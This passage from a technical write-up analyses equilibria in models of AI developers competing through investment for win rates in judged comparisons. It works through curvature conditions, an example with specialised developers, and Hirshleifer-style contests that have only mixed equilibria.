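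For the logistic function, ρ = 1, and the condition requires e^{f(x)} to be concave. If f(x) = a log(1 + x), then e^{f(x)} = (1 + x)^a, so a can be at most 1. If capability is proportional to investment, the condition fails.

The condition is stricter than the proof requires, since payoffs need to be concave only within the cap. Suppose that σ is the cumulative normal distribution, another common model of comparisons. Then σ″(z)/σ′(z) = −z, which has no upper bound, so no finite ρ exists. But a cap on investment also limits how far behind a developer can be. With f(x) = a log(1 + x) and a cap of 10, the largest possible gap is a log 11, or about 2.4a. If ρ is set to this value, the condition holds when a is at most about 0.64. As with the kink in the duopoly's price, it is better to truncate before checking concavity.

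### An equilibrium with specialised developers

Raman and colleagues give an example with two developers and two capabilities of equal weight. Developer 1 is better at improving the first capability, and developer 2 at improving the second:

F_1(x) = (log(1 + x_1), ¼ log(1 + x_2)) and F_2(x) = (¼ log(1 + x_1), log(1 + x_2)).

In these formulas, x_1 and x_2 are one developer's investments in the two capabilities. The cost of a total investment s is s/18, so the cap is 18. The coefficients of the logarithms are at most 1, so the curvature condition holds when σ is logistic. In the paper's equilibrium, developer 1 invests (1,0) and developer 2 invests (0,1).

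To check this, fix developer 2 at (0,1). If developer 1 invests x in the first capability, it wins those comparisons with probability (1 + x)/(2 + x). Half the weight is on that capability, so the marginal gain is

1/(2(2 + x)²),

which is 1/18 at x = 1, exactly the marginal cost. In the second capability, developer 1 is behind by log 2 and wins with probability 1/3. The slope of σ there is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so the first bit of investment has a marginal gain of ½ × ¼ × 2/9 = 1/36, which is less than it costs. Because the payoff is concave, these two slopes show that (1,0) is a best response. The same calculation with the roles reversed works for developer 2.

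Each developer's payoff is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 − 1/18 = 4/9. Each would get 1/2 if neither invested. The two win rates add up to 1 and payoffs are strictly concave, so the equilibrium is unique by the argument from constant-sum games.

### When small leads are decisive

Raman and colleagues also describe a case with no pure equilibrium. Two developers compete on one capability, which equals the amount invested. Each unit of investment costs α, and

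σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−τz}),

where a larger τ means that the judges distinguish more sharply between the models. The slope of σ is steepest at a tie, where it equals τ/4. If τ is at most 4α, investment never pays for itself, and both developers invest nothing in equilibrium. This happens even though the curvature condition fails, so that condition isn't necessary for existence.

If τ is above 4α, no pure equilibrium exists. Take τ = 1 and α = 0.2, which makes the cap 5:

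1. The developers can't be tied. A little more investment would raise a developer's win rate by 0.25 per unit at a cost of 0.2 per unit. At a tie at the cap, each would rather invest nothing.
2. If one is behind, it must be investing nothing. The win rate is convex for a developer that is behind, so its payoff can't have a peak strictly between zero and the leader's investment.
3. The leader's best response to zero is 0.96, which gives it 0.53. The other developer then gets 0.28, but could get 0.34 by investing twice as much as the leader.

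Step 3 works for every τ above 4α. If the leader invests x, the other developer's gain from jumping to 2x is

σ(x) − 2αx − σ(−x) = 2(σ(x) − αx − ½),

which is twice what the leader gains by investing x instead of nothing. So whenever it is worth taking the lead, it is also worth leapfrogging the leader.

If the developers in the numerical example take turns responding to each other, one invests 0.96, the other invests 1.92, and the first then raises its investment to 2.89. The second then does best by dropping to zero, the first cuts back to 0.96, and the cycle repeats. None of these investments is near the cap.

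The quasi-concavity condition fails. Against a rival who invests 1.92, a developer gets 0.13 from investing nothing, 0.08 from investing 0.96 and 0.15 from investing 2.89. Truncation still works because investing more than 5 costs more than a developer could gain at any win rate, so investing nothing strictly dominates it. Payoffs are continuous on [0,5], so Glicksberg's theorem gives a mixed equilibrium of the capped game. By the same dominance, this is also an equilibrium without the cap.

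In this example we can find the mixed equilibrium. Suppose that each developer invests either 0 or some amount x. For a developer to be indifferent between them, whatever probabilities the rival uses, we need

σ(x) − ½ = 0.2x,

which gives x ≈ 1.78. For x to be a peak of the expected payoff, the rival must invest nothing with probability p, where pσ′(x) + (1 − p)/4 = 0.2. This gives p ≈ 0.40. Each developer then expects about 0.286 from either investment and less from any other.

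Economists call this game the Hirshleifer contest, after Jack Hirshleifer's 1989 model in which winning depends on the difference in spending instead of the ratio. Ewerhart and Sun (2018), in *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest*, proved that the version with two identical players has a unique equilibrium, in which players use only finitely many spending levels, including zero. For contests with more players, who may value the prize differently, Ewerhart and Sun (2024), in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, found pure equilibria in which at most one player spends anything when the outcome is fairly noisy. When there is little noise, some players randomise.

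In the limit as τ grows, the developer that invests more always wins, so payoffs jump at every tie and Glicksberg's theorem no longer applies. A mixed equilibrium still exists. With α = 0.2, each developer draws its investment uniformly from [0,5]. An investment of x then wins with probability x/5 and costs x/5, so every amount up to 5 gives an expected payoff of zero, and any larger amount gives a loss. In the earlier examples, equilibrium investments were far below the cap, but here they range all the way up to it.
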